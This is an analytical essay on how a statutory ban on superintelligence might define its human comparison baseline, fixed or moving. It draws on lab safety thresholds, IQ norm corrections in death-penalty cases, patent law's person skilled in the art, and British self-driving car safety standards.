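Forecasters need definitions that keep their meaning for a long time. On the forecasting website Metaculus, users estimate how soon superintelligence will follow an early form of AGI. The question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), can stay open until 2150. It defines superintelligence as an AI that can perform any task humans can perform in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in their domain. In about October 2025, the 332 forecasters' estimate was 32.6 months.

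Even this definition does not completely fix the baseline, because the year 2021 applies to the tasks but may not apply to "the best humans". An AI that could beat the chess champion of 2021 might still lose to the champion of 2040. A statute copying the definition would need to specify a year for both the tasks and the humans.

In late 2019, researchers fixed a date less explicitly by asking AI experts when machines would be able to do almost every task that humans "are able to do currently" (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). That wording works in a survey because everyone answers at about the same time, but a court might apply a statute decades after its passage.

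Companies also use fixed dates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for handling models that could cause severe harm, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the thresholds. A model reaches the "high" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021". For AI self-improvement, the comparison is with OpenAI's researchers and their "2024 baseline". The people in these comparisons have quite different tools, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the researchers had it but the novices don't.

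These thresholds may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework as its Astra model approached a critical level of cyber capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level, and still linked to the April 2025 update of the framework. It describes the critical level as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many "well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. This definition contains no date, and protection at a typical bank or power station improves over time, so the cyber threshold probably moves even though two of the other thresholds are fixed.

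Anthropic used to measure its threshold for automated AI research against a fixed period. Under version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, AI would reach the threshold by compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic (2026) explains that some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but the company meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

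The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July no longer names those years. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. If progress without AI would have multiplied the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase.

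The second rate is close to a fixed-date baseline, because it comes from a period before AI contributed much to Anthropic's research. The first is a moving baseline for unaided researchers, and would rise if Anthropic hired more of them or bought more chips. Since progress has to be double both rates, the threshold can rise with the first rate but can't fall below double the historical rate.

In November 2026 Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's filings for its stock-market listing. In an earlier filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the filing dated 10 November, it said that it had, based on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its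 newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

Outsiders would struggle to check the November determination. In August, Anthropic had reported that leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, and Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

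When an estimate is that close to the limit, the choice of baseline period could decide the result. METR's separate study of acceleration compared current progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the study's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Researchers already had some AI help during the baseline period. If that help sped them up, the acceleration relative to research without AI is larger than METR's figure.

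A footnote in Anthropic's policy sets a different kind of fixed date, which limits the AI that people in the comparison may use. One of the policy's weapons thresholds depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" means in a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023".

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something closer to a moving baseline. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that calls for limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. The limits would change as confidence in safety improves and as human capabilities grow. If "human capabilities" includes what people can do with AI, the limits could rise with the systems they are meant to restrain, as in the table. But developers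 would also have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate, so a rise in human capabilities would not be enough to permit a more capable system.

### IQ norms in death-penalty cases

American courts have argued for two decades about how to handle an outdated human baseline. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, and left the states to decide who qualifies. The definition usually includes an IQ of about 70 or below and difficulties in everyday life that began in childhood.

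An IQ score compares a person with a norm group, a sample of people whom the publisher tested when it prepared that edition. The publisher sets their average at 100. Through most of the twentieth century, average performance rose by about 0.3 points a year, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. As norms get older, an average person therefore scores more than 100 on them. The usual correction is

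corrected score = score − 0.3 × age of the norms in years

A defendant who scores 73 on norms that are 18 years old has a corrected score of 73 − 5.4 = 67.6. He scores above 70 compared with people 18 years ago but below 70 compared with people today.

Courts have disagreed about whether to make this correction. In *Walker v. True* (2005), a federal appeals court told the trial judge to consider the evidence for it. The same year, in *Bowling v. Commonwealth*, Kentucky's highest court refused to go beyond a state statute that set the limit at 70 and did not mention old norms. Tennessee's highest court ruled in *Coleman v. State* (2011) that experts could take the Flynn effect into account. Texas took a middle position in *Ex parte Cathey* (2014), letting judges and juries consider the effect when deciding how much to trust a score, but not subtract points from it.

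In *Hamm v. Smith*, heard in December 2025, the question before the Supreme Court was how to weigh several IQ scores together. Joseph Smith, an Alabama prisoner, had five scores between 72 and 78. That question would matter to a regulator whose test panels gave different results, but it is separate from which year's norms to use. Correcting for outdated norms could still have mattered to someone in Smith's position, since it would lower a score of 72 to below 70 if the norms were seven years old.

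Many of these disputes arose because legislators specified a number but not the year of the norms it was based on. A ban on AI that exceeds "human cognitive performance" would specify neither a number nor a year.

The case for correcting IQ scores doesn't automatically apply to AI. Doctors diagnose intellectual disability by comparing a person with others of the same age and time, so up-to-date norms suit the purpose. But a ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent a danger, which might be just as great even if people became more capable.

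The IQ cases also suggest that correcting an old baseline by formula is risky. The 0.3-point figure is an average over many tests and decades, and in Norway the trend reversed among men born after the mid-1970s. A formula for AI-assisted people would be much less reliable, because their performance depends on products that companies replace every few months.

### What year does an undated "human" refer to?

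American courts usually give a statute's words the ordinary meaning they had when Congress passed it. In *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), the Supreme Court interpreted "contracts of employment" in a 1925 law. The phrase now suggests a job as an employee, but in 1925 it also covered independent contractors, so the Court read the law to include them.

This rule settles what a word means, but it may not settle which facts the word applies to. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the Court interpreted "money" in a 1937 railway tax law. The majority held that the word must always mean a medium of exchange, but that what serves as one can change over time. "Human performance" might likewise keep a fixed meaning while the level of performance it refers to changes. An originalist judge could therefore adopt a moving baseline without inconsistency.

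A drafter who writes "current human performance" to keep the baseline up to date might instead fix it at the day the law passed. In *Carcieri v. Salazar* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a 1934 law covering tribes "now under Federal jurisdiction" referred to tribes under federal jurisdiction in 1934, and a court could read "current" the same way.

British courts presume that an Act is "always speaking", so they apply it to the world as it is when the case comes up. The House of Lords did this in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003). The case concerned a 1990 Act regulating human embryos, which it described in terms of fertilisation because nobody then expected embryos made by cloning. The judges held that the Act covered cloned embryos too, since they were essentially the same kind of thing and Parliament's purpose applied equally to them.

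A British court would therefore probably start from people as they are at the time of the trial. If nearly every accountant used AI by then, the court might count the AI as part of normal human performance. But the court in *Quintavalle* also relied heavily on Parliament's purpose, and a prosecutor could argue that Parliament would not have passed a ban on superintelligence that weakened as AI improved. The presumption also has limits. In a 2023 tax case, the Supreme Court refused to treat digital editions as "newspapers", even though many readers had switched to them.

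Neither country's rule reliably determines whether an undated "human" baseline is fixed or moves with the population. A drafter can settle this by naming a year. Courts can work with a dated comparison, as they already do in patent cases, where they judge an invention against what skilled people knew at the filing date.

### The objections to each design

A fixed baseline gets harder to apply over time. By 2045, most of the accountants of 2026 will have retired, and the rest will have had nearly twenty years to get used to AI. If a prosecutor needed to know how the accountants of 2026 would have done on a new task, nobody could run the test. Jobs created after 2026 will have no baseline at all.

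A definition with a fixed baseline may also come to cover ordinary tools. In 1999, Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to fall under American export limits on high-performance computers, and Apple needed a licence to sell it in dozens of countries. The government had written the limits for much rarer machines and soon raised them. An AI law with a baseline fixed at 2026 could end up banning the software in a hearing aid or a tractor.

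A fixed baseline is more likely to ban harmless technology in later years if it was set low. A median-human baseline fixed at 2026 could ban a great deal of harmless software by 2040. A baseline of expert teams plus a large margin would ban much less of it, because everyday products such as hearing aids rarely need to outperform teams of experts. A technology can also remain dangerous after it becomes common. If every laptop in 2040 could design a pathogen better than the best laboratories of 2026, that would be a reason to keep the ban.

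The main objection to a moving baseline is that the ban loosens without anyone deciding to loosen it. In the table, the AI becomes 32 times as capable in five years and stays legal throughout. Companies could also raise the limit themselves by giving their products to more people.

Supporters of a moving baseline can reply that people have become 32 times as capable too, so they are no less able to control the AI than before. This is a good reply where AI helps defenders as much as attackers, which may be true of software flaws, since people who want to fix a flaw can use the same tool to find it. The reply is much weaker for biological weapons, because human immune systems don't improve when AI does. People also couldn't count on any part of their 32-fold improvement that came from the AI they were trying to control.

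A moving baseline can also tighten the ban by accident. Suppose the law bans any AI that scores at least twice as high as unaided people, who score 100. An AI that scores 180 is legal. If people stop practising and their score falls by 17%, the limit drops from 200 to 166, so the same AI becomes illegal and its developer could face prison.

### Combining the two

A legislature could keep the fixed date by archiving the results of people tested at that time, for use when they can no longer be tested. A government laboratory would test a large sample of people in 2026 and store the tasks, each person's full answers and scores, the time they took and the tools they used. Later examiners would need the full answers to correct marking errors. The laboratory would also have to keep some tasks secret from developers.

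TasteVal, the test of AI research skill described earlier, already works somewhat like this, because its organisers compare new models with the experts' earlier attempts. Repeating the comparison exactly also requires the AI model that did every contestant's programming, so an archive would have to preserve that model as well as written records. Models with published parameters are easy to store, but the law would have to require companies to deposit copies of any others.

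If the software were stored, regulators could also test living people but let them use only the AI tools of a past year. Anthropic's footnote about 2023 models is a simple version of this. Such a test would remove the main cause of drift, since new AI could no longer raise the human score, and it would let regulators set new tasks. However, people in 2040 might be clumsy with the software of 2026. They would need training first, or the baseline would be too low.

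Regulators could add new tasks to an archive by linking old tests to new ones. Publishers of IQ tests do this by giving the old and new editions to the same people and comparing the scores. But errors accumulate with each link. If each link has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, nine links in a row have a standard error of 2 × √9 = 6 points, which could exceed the margin in the law.

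Another option is to let the limit on AI fall but never rise. Regulators would test people regularly and use the lowest result so far as the baseline. The limit would stay the same if AI-assisted people improved, but fall if unaided people lost skills. This might suit a legislature worried that people were becoming less able to supervise AI.

This design biases the baseline downward, because the lowest result is likely to be one that random error pushed down. If people's ability stayed constant and each annual test had a standard error of 3 points, the lowest of ten results would on average be about 4.6 points below the true value. A drafter could reduce this bias by lowering the baseline only after a second test had confirmed the fall. The limit could still drop below the level of a product already on sale, so the law would need to give developers time to withdraw it.

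A simpler hybrid is to fix the date and let the legislature choose a new one by vote. Regulators could publish new human results every few years to show whether the old baseline had begun to ban harmless tools, but only the legislature could change the limit. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a similar procedure for its definition of "advanced" systems.

The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline matters most when legislators can't agree. A fixed baseline keeps the old limit in force until companies that want a higher one persuade the legislature to raise it. If the baseline moves with AI-assisted people, the limit keeps rising unless the people worried about that win a vote to stop it. Companies that sell AI will usually have more money for lobbying than their opponents, and they will find it easier to block a bill than to pass one.

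## What does patent law's skilled person teach?

Patent courts have been comparing inventions with an imaginary human for 175 years, so they have already faced most of the choices that superintelligence bills leave open. To be patented, an invention must be new, and it must not have been obvious to a person skilled in the art, a notional practitioner in the invention's field. If a chemist replaces one common solvent with another, the mixture may be new, but any competent chemist could have thought of it, so it can't be patented.

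A patent is a temporary monopoly, and the public gains little by granting one for an advance that somebody would soon have made anyway. In *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), the US Supreme Court struck down a patent on clay and porcelain doorknobs because any skilled mechanic could have replaced the usual wood or metal with them. In 1941, the Court instead required a "flash of creative genius". That made patents much harder to get, and critics complained that nobody could tell what counted as a flash. In 1952, Congress replaced the test with a comparison to a person of ordinary skill.

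### The American test

Congress's rule, now section 103 of the U.S. patent statute (*Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter*), bars a patent if the invention as a whole "would have been obvious" to a person of ordinary skill before the inventor applied.

The Supreme Court explained how to apply the rule in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), and the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) still tell examiners to follow the same steps. An examiner looks at the prior art, meaning what was already public, identifies how the invention differs from it, and determines how skilled an ordinary person in the field is. The examiner then decides whether such a person would have found the difference obvious. Commercial success, a long-felt need or other people's failed attempts can be evidence that the invention was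 not obvious.

Five factors help set the level of skill: the problems people in the field encounter, their past solutions to those problems, how fast innovations arrive, how sophisticated the technology is, and how educated the field's workers are. One or two of these may decide a particular case.

Ryan Abbott's *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) describes a dispute over the level of skill in *Mobil Oil v. Amoco Chemicals*, a case about catalysts for refining petroleum. The expert for Mobil, which owned the patents, said that an ordinary researcher had a bachelor's degree and two or three years' experience, while the expert for Amoco, which wanted the patents struck down, said a doctorate and several years' experience. The court chose at least a master's degree and two or three years of experience.

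Qualifications don't fully determine what a person can do, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007) shows. Teleflex held the rights to a patent on an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor on a fixed part. Adjustable pedals and sensors already existed, and one earlier pedal had a fixed pivot that was ideal for a sensor. But its designer was trying to solve a different problem, so the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, thought an ordinary engineer would have had no reason to start from that pedal.

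The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It described the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can combine ideas from several patents and will try the known options when there are only a few. All the courts were considering someone with a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent experience, who knew about pedal systems, but the Supreme Court expected more of that person. If a superintelligence bill specified "a qualified accountant", judges could similarly disagree about how resourceful a qualified accountant is.

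### How patent law answers the baseline questions

The skilled person is ordinary by the standards of the field, much like the median skilled adult on DeepMind's scale. In some fields that is a high standard. *Genentech's Patent*, an English case from the late 1980s, concerned genetic engineering. A later judge described the real people in that field as "rather clever", although the skilled person is supposed to have no inventive ability.

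Courts presume that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art, which no real engineer does. Judge Learned Hand called this figure a "mythically omniscient worker". A drafter could likewise give the human baseline ordinary ability and unlimited knowledge, but that baseline would be much harder to beat on tests of knowledge than any real panel.

The skilled person can also be a research or production team where that is more appropriate than one person, according to *Person skilled in the art*, part of the European Patent Office's guidelines for examiners. In one European case, the appeal board reasoned that a semiconductor expert with a plasma problem would in real life consult a plasma specialist.

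The British Court of Appeal's decision in *Schlumberger Holdings Limited v Electromagnetic Geoservices AS* (2010) depended almost entirely on who was in the team. The patent covered a way of checking for oil under the sea. Seismic surveys could find promising layers of rock, but only drilling could show whether a layer held oil or water. Each well cost about $25 million, and roughly one in ten succeeded. The inventors used electromagnetic surveying, which a very small group of academics already practised for other purposes. Only two sets of suitable equipment existed in the world.

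The patent owner's barrister conceded that the idea was technically obvious, at least at first sight, if the notional team included one of those academics. The trial judge included one and held the patent invalid. The Court of Appeal left the academics out and upheld the patent. It held that the test depended on the combined skills of real research teams at the time, and oil companies had not been hiring these specialists. Lord Justice Jacob compared the case to James Dyson's bagless vacuum cleaner. Cyclone experts might have found Dyson's design obvious, but vacuum-cleaner companies didn't employ any.

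This suggests a way to define an expert team in a ban on superintelligence. The law could refer to the teams that leading firms employed for a task on a stated date, and witnesses could describe those teams from records. A court would then have less freedom to imagine an ideal team drawn from anyone in the world. The rule would work badly for new tasks, because no firm would have a team for them yet.

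In the same judgment, Lord Justice Jacob held that the skilled team used to judge whether an invention is obvious can differ from the one used to judge whether the patent explains how to make it work. Readers of the patent know which experts to bring in, but earlier researchers did not. A court might similarly decide that "human" means one group in a bill's definition of superintelligence and another where the bill refers to speeding up research.

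The EPO presumes that the skilled person has the tools for the routine work and experiments that are normal in the field, so the standard can rise as those tools improve, without anyone amending it. In *Antibody Claims*, Bucher criticises an example from biotechnology. Antibodies are proteins that bind to a particular target, and scientists now have standard methods for producing new ones. The EPO's 2026 guidelines treat an alternative antibody as obvious if its maker used only known techniques, even if they had to do a lot of routine work.

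A drafter could borrow the phrase "normal for the field" to decide which tools the humans in a superintelligence test may use. Software developers could then use AI, because nearly all of them already do, while people in a field that had barely adopted AI could not. That is realistic, but the baseline would change as each field's normal tools changed.

Obviousness is judged as of each application's filing date. Before 16 March 2013, American examiners used the date of the invention instead, as the USPTO's *Updated Guidance for Making a Proper Determination of Obviousness* (2024) explains. An invention from 2000 that looks trivial now can keep its patent if it wasn't obvious then.

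Patent law's answer is weakest on the margin, or how large an advance must be. Gregory Mandel, a legal scholar, argues that the obviousness standard is indeterminate partly because nobody has specified this margin. He also blames the lack of a defined baseline level of skill, and the difficulty that judges and jurors without technical training have in thinking like someone who has it. A drafter who borrowed the skilled person would therefore still have to define the margin from scratch.

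### Abbott's inventive machine

Abbott argues that the definition of the skilled person should change with the machines that real researchers use. For now, he would add a sixth factor, "technologies used by active workers", to the five used to determine the level of skill. If ordinary petroleum researchers had an AI that could search every known catalyst and test variations on a design, the court would ask what a researcher with that AI would have found obvious.

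He goes further for fields where researchers routinely use what he calls inventive machines, AI systems whose contribution would make them inventors if they were people. In those fields, he would define the skilled person as someone using such a machine or, preferably, as the machine itself. Otherwise, people could patent whatever an ordinary worker's computer produced on request. The patent office would identify these fields by requiring applicants to disclose when a machine had done an inventor's work and counting the disclosures by field.

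The office would then have to choose a machine. Abbott imagines one AI with 35% of a field's research market and another with 20%. Using only the market leader would be unfair to its owner, since the leader's own inventions would be especially likely to be obvious to it. If the office used both, it could refuse a patent when the invention would be obvious to either machine, or only when it would be obvious to both. If each machine independently had a 60% chance of reproducing an invention, the "either" rule would refuse 84% of such patents and the "both" rule 36%. Abbott prefers the "both" rule because it rewards a company whose machine outperforms a competitor's.

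One way to apply the standard would be to give a machine all the public information on a problem and a fixed time, such as a day, to solve it. If the machine reproduced the invention, the invention would count as obvious. Abbott thinks expert testimony about what the machine could do would usually be more practical than running it. Running it would at least replace guesswork about an imaginary person, but the machine would have to date from the time of the application. An AI trained in 2026 may have read a patent filed in 2020, so it could reproduce the invention from memory. Patent offices would therefore need archived models, as a regulator would for a fixed-date baseline.

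Abbott expects that if machines keep improving, every invention will eventually be obvious to commonly used computers. Patents would then end, at least in their present form. He doesn't think this would be a disaster, because people would no longer need the promise of a patent to get things invented.

Other writers were less convinced. Before the proposal's formal publication, the patent blog Written Description (2018) doubted that it would make decisions more predictable or produce better results. Romm (2021), in *Putting the Person in PHOSITA* ("person having ordinary skill in the art"), defends the human's place in the standard. Dan Burk (2021) cites Abbott's article in a discussion of AI and patents, alongside another scholar's remark that technological change rarely creates new legal problems.

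Abbott's modest proposal is stronger than his radical one. A court that ignored the software engineers routinely use would misjudge what they find obvious, and the existing factors can probably account for that software. Replacing the person with a machine requires the court to choose a product, and products quickly become outdated. One of Abbott's two main examples is IBM's Watson, and IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business three years after the article appeared.

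### What the patent offices have done

The USPTO has been collecting opinions on how AI affects the skilled person since 2019. Its request for comments in the Federal Register (2024) summarises the earlier responses. Some argued that AI could not affect the skilled person because machines are not persons. Others thought the existing factors could already account for AI. Many agreed that wider use of AI would change the standard, but some warned the office against assuming that every field had adopted AI.

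By 2023 commenters disagreed more sharply. Some argued that using AI to develop an invention should not make it any more likely to be judged obvious. They have some support in section 103, under which an invention can't be denied a patent because of how it was made. Others wanted AI's contribution to count as obvious, either automatically or unless the applicant proved otherwise.

In its 2024 request, the office asked whether "person" means a human, how it should decide which AI tools are in common use in a field, and what happens if an AI model's training data is more recent than the filing date. Drafters of a superintelligence bill would have to answer much the same questions. The office stated that the request was not guidance and took no position.

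Its other guidance has mostly avoided the issue. The obviousness guidance of February 2024 didn't address AI, as the law firm Manatt noted in *U.S. Patent Office Updates Guidance on Obviousness but Sidesteps Use of AI*. The office's November 2025 guidance on AI-assisted inventions (Federal Register, 2025) concerns who counts as the inventor. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) notes that this guidance binds examiners but not courts.

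According to Vorys' *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*, the USPTO requires the developers of its own language models to apply a conventional skilled person, without a wide-ranging AI tool. Officials added that they were monitoring court decisions. In October 2025 the office began a pilot that gives applicants AI-generated prior art searches before examination. An examiner may therefore have better tools than the imaginary skilled person whose judgment they are trying to predict.

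Courts are still deciding obviousness cases nearly twenty years after *KSR*. *The ‘Captain Obvious’ Approach, Part Two* (McDavit, 2026) discusses one of them, the Federal Circuit's November 2026 opinion in *In re Netlist*.

European examiners use a different sequence, which *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach* (2025) sets out. They find the closest prior art, identify how the invention differs from it, state the technical problem that the difference solves, and ask whether the solution would have been obvious to the skilled person. AI could enter at the last step, as one of the tools normally used in the field. An EPO appeal board considered a narrower point in T 1193/23 (2025), where a party relied on ChatGPT to interpret a patent's wording. The board held that the growing use of chatbots doesn't by itself show that their answers match what a skilled person understood at the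 relevant time.

### The same change has opposite effects

A stronger baseline makes patents harder to get, but it makes a ban on superintelligence easier to escape. Suppose an ordinary engineer scores 50 on some scale of ability without AI and 70 with it. An invention that requires a score of 60 deserves a patent if the court compares it with what the engineer could do without AI, but not if the court compares it with what the engineer could do with AI. Under a ban, an AI that scores 60 would be illegal if the baseline is the engineer without AI, and legal if the baseline is the engineer with AI.

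The lawyers in a case like *Mobil* would therefore have to swap arguments. A company defending its patent wants the court to believe that ordinary researchers are not very capable. If the same company were defending its AI against a ban, it would argue that ordinary researchers have doctorates and the latest software.

Abbott divides the history of invention into five phases, each with its own comparator. The table's last column applies each comparator to a ban on AI that exceeds it.

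| Phase | Who invents | Abbott's comparator | What a ban would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | A person | AI that exceeds unaided people |
| 2 | Mostly people, with some specialised AI | A person with computer help | AI that exceeds people with that help |
| 3 | People and specialised AI in competition | A person with AI, or the specialised AI | AI that exceeds the field's usual methods |
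| 4 | Mostly specialised AI and AGI | AGI, with specialised AI to help it | Only AI well beyond people |
| 5 | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Only a superintelligence that exceeds the usual ones |

By the fifth phase, patents have ended and the ban covers almost nothing. Abbott guessed that AGI would arrive about 25 years after he wrote, starting the fourth phase. If a court accepted Greg Brockman's view that OpenAI has already reached AGI, a ban with Abbott's comparator could be in its fourth phase after seven years instead of 25.

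In patent law, a more capable skilled person sometimes helps the applicant. A patent has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and someone with a powerful AI needs less explanation. The EPO uses the same level of skill to judge obviousness, so a higher standard makes that test harder for the applicant to pass but makes the description requirement easier to meet. A ban that only compares AI with people has no second rule to offset the effect of a higher standard.

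Patent courts also update the comparator because an inventor should get a monopoly only for going beyond what people can now do routinely. In *KSR*, the Supreme Court reasoned that each advance, once shared, sets "a new threshold" for the next. This reason doesn't apply to a ban, because a dangerous AI doesn't become safe when its abilities become routine.

Patent law fixes the skilled person's abilities at each application's filing date, so later applicants face a more capable person. A ban that copied this rule might compare a system trained in 2027 with the people of 2027, and one trained in 2035 with the people of 2035. Each developer would know which year's people mattered, and a system that was legal when trained would stay legal. But the limit would rise as better AI made people more capable. To prevent that, the ban would need a single date for every system.

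### Judging one invention afterwards

Deciding a patent case is a far smaller task than deciding, under a superintelligence ban, whether an AI exceeds people in "most domains". A patent court compares a particular invention with what was already known in one field or a few related ones. Even so, the trial in *Mobil* took three weeks, with a transcript of more than 3,300 pages and over 800 exhibits. If a ban required the same effort in each of 100 domains, the trial would last almost six years. That estimate is too high, because the *Mobil* court also had other issues to decide.

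Patent courts also judge an invention after everyone involved understands it. This causes hindsight bias, because a solution looks easier once someone has explained it, but it also gives the expert witnesses something definite to discuss. In *Schlumberger*, the patent owner could point out that nobody had adopted the idea for years, and that the academics were excited when someone finally did. A prosecutor could similarly use failed attempts to show that a task was beyond human ability on the date named in a ban, if enough people had seriously tried it.

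Regulators testing an AI can often give the same tasks to real people, while patent courts usually have to imagine how a skilled person would have responded. Real scores would not settle every dispute about the baseline, but with them a jury would not need to guess how creative an ordinary professional is.

Patent judges often disagree, even about one invention with a clear date. The trial court in *KSR* found the pedal obvious, the Federal Circuit sent the question back for trial, and the Supreme Court agreed with the trial court. The inventor, who had applied for the patent in August 2000, waited more than six years for a final answer. The law tolerates this delay because an inventor who is unsure can still apply, and the usual consequence of being wrong is a refusal or, later, the loss of the patent.

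Under the Sanders–Casar ban, a developer who guessed wrong about which humans a court would choose as the baseline could go to prison. The developer would need to know the baseline before training the system, when there would be no finished AI for an expert witness to examine.

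## How has driving law compared machines with people?

British driving law requires a comparison with people before a self-driving car may go on the road, whereas patent courts compare an invention with a notional person after someone has made it. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), which became law on 20 May 2024, requires the transport secretary to publish principles for judging whether a car can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

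The careful and competent driver is an ideal, like patent law's skilled person. Real drivers get tired and look at their phones. Parliament chose this ideal driver as the standard and left ministers to work out what such a driver can do.

### Careful and competent, or merely average?

The choice followed a long review by two official law-reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. Their report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), summarised 89 responses on three possible standards. Of these, 27% favoured a car that was safer than the average driver, and 25% one as safe as a competent and careful driver. Only 6% chose a car as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. The rest wanted variations or something else.

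Developers who favoured the average driver argued that a higher bar would keep cars that could already save lives off the road. But the average includes drivers who are drunk, drowsy, drugged or disqualified. A car that only had to beat that average could cause some of the collisions those drivers cause, and the regulator would have to accept them as normal. People don't accept such collisions from human drivers, and courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving.

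The Law Commissions recommended that ministers set the standard, and did not reject the average driver themselves. They thought that how much risk the public should accept was a political question. The government then proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that self-driving cars could meet this one.

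Two of the other suggestions resemble choices that a superintelligence bill would have to make. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, wanted to compare self-driving cars with an assisted human, meaning a competent driver using the most advanced driver assistance available in the UK. The Law Commissions also raised the possibility of using ordinary crash statistics but leaving out the harm caused by people who were drunk, drugged, unlicensed or disqualified. This would keep a real population as the baseline but remove its worst drivers.

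### The draft principles of 2026

The government published its draft principles on 17 June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes a standard "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. The department objected to a higher standard mainly because nobody had defined one. When people described a driver better than careful and competent, they mostly listed the same behaviour as for a careful and competent driver. A higher standard would also exceed the international rules, and the department expected this to delay the cars and their safety benefits.

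It also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or matching the safety of the best few per cent of them. British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target. Suppose people have one injury crash every 2 million miles on average. A trial fleet that drove 2 million miles without one would be only weak evidence of greater safety, because ordinary drivers would have a 37% chance of doing the same. Collision statistics also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a car.

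The draft therefore describes behaviour, with principles such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and driving predictably. The last of its ten principles covers comparisons with people, and comes closest to specifying a population. Under this principle, any data on human drivers should come from comparable places and represent drivers in Great Britain who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". The country matters because, as the Law Commissions noted, road deaths in some American states and EU countries are more than four times as high as in Britain. The draft does not specify what car these drivers have, so Thatcham's question about driver assistance remains open.

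The department also describes how other regulators are making the phrase more concrete. Britain's driving-test agency has adapted the framework its examiners use for people. For its assessment of automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The Dutch definition is a useful model for other drafters because it refers to people whom a regulator could find and test.

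The consultation closed on 9 September, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported the draft on behalf of the transport-technology industry. The government still has to make the detailed regulations, which its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* scheduled for the second half of 2027. By the time the scheme is working, more than three years will have passed since Parliament chose a human baseline.

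### A driver made of numbers

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads, at first up to 60 km/h and now up to 130 km/h. A system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide what is preventable, the regulation's guidance uses a simulated driver, a numerical version of a careful driver. If the simulated driver would have avoided the collision, the system should too.

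The guidance offers two such drivers. The simpler one can only brake, and reacts to another car moving into its lane as follows:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| The other car's movement becomes noticeable | Its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane |
| The driver judges the risk | 0.4 seconds |
| The driver begins to brake | 0.75 seconds later |
| Braking builds up to full strength | A further 0.6 seconds |
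| Full braking | 0.774g, or about 7.6 m/s² |

Suppose the driver is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing a steady 40 km/h starts to move in ahead. If v is the difference in speed in metres per second, and a is the full braking rate, the gap needed to avoid a collision is

d = 1.75v − 0.06a + (v − 0.3a)² / 2a

The first term is the distance the driver would close in the 1.75 seconds before full braking if the car didn't slow. The second subtracts the distance saved while the braking builds up, and the third adds the distance closed under full braking. Here v is 5.6 m/s, so d is about 10 metres. If the gap is 11 metres when the other car's movement becomes noticeable, the driver avoids a collision, so the machine must as well. If the gap is 9 metres, the driver hits the other car, and the collision counts as unpreventable.

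The result of this calculation depends mostly on reaction time. A distracted person who took one second longer to start braking would need about 15.5 metres. A machine that started braking after 0.2 seconds, instead of the human's 1.15, would need only 4.7 metres. The regulation states that a system may prevent some collisions that a person could not. It also requires a system to avoid any collision that it can avoid safely, even if the human model would not have avoided it.

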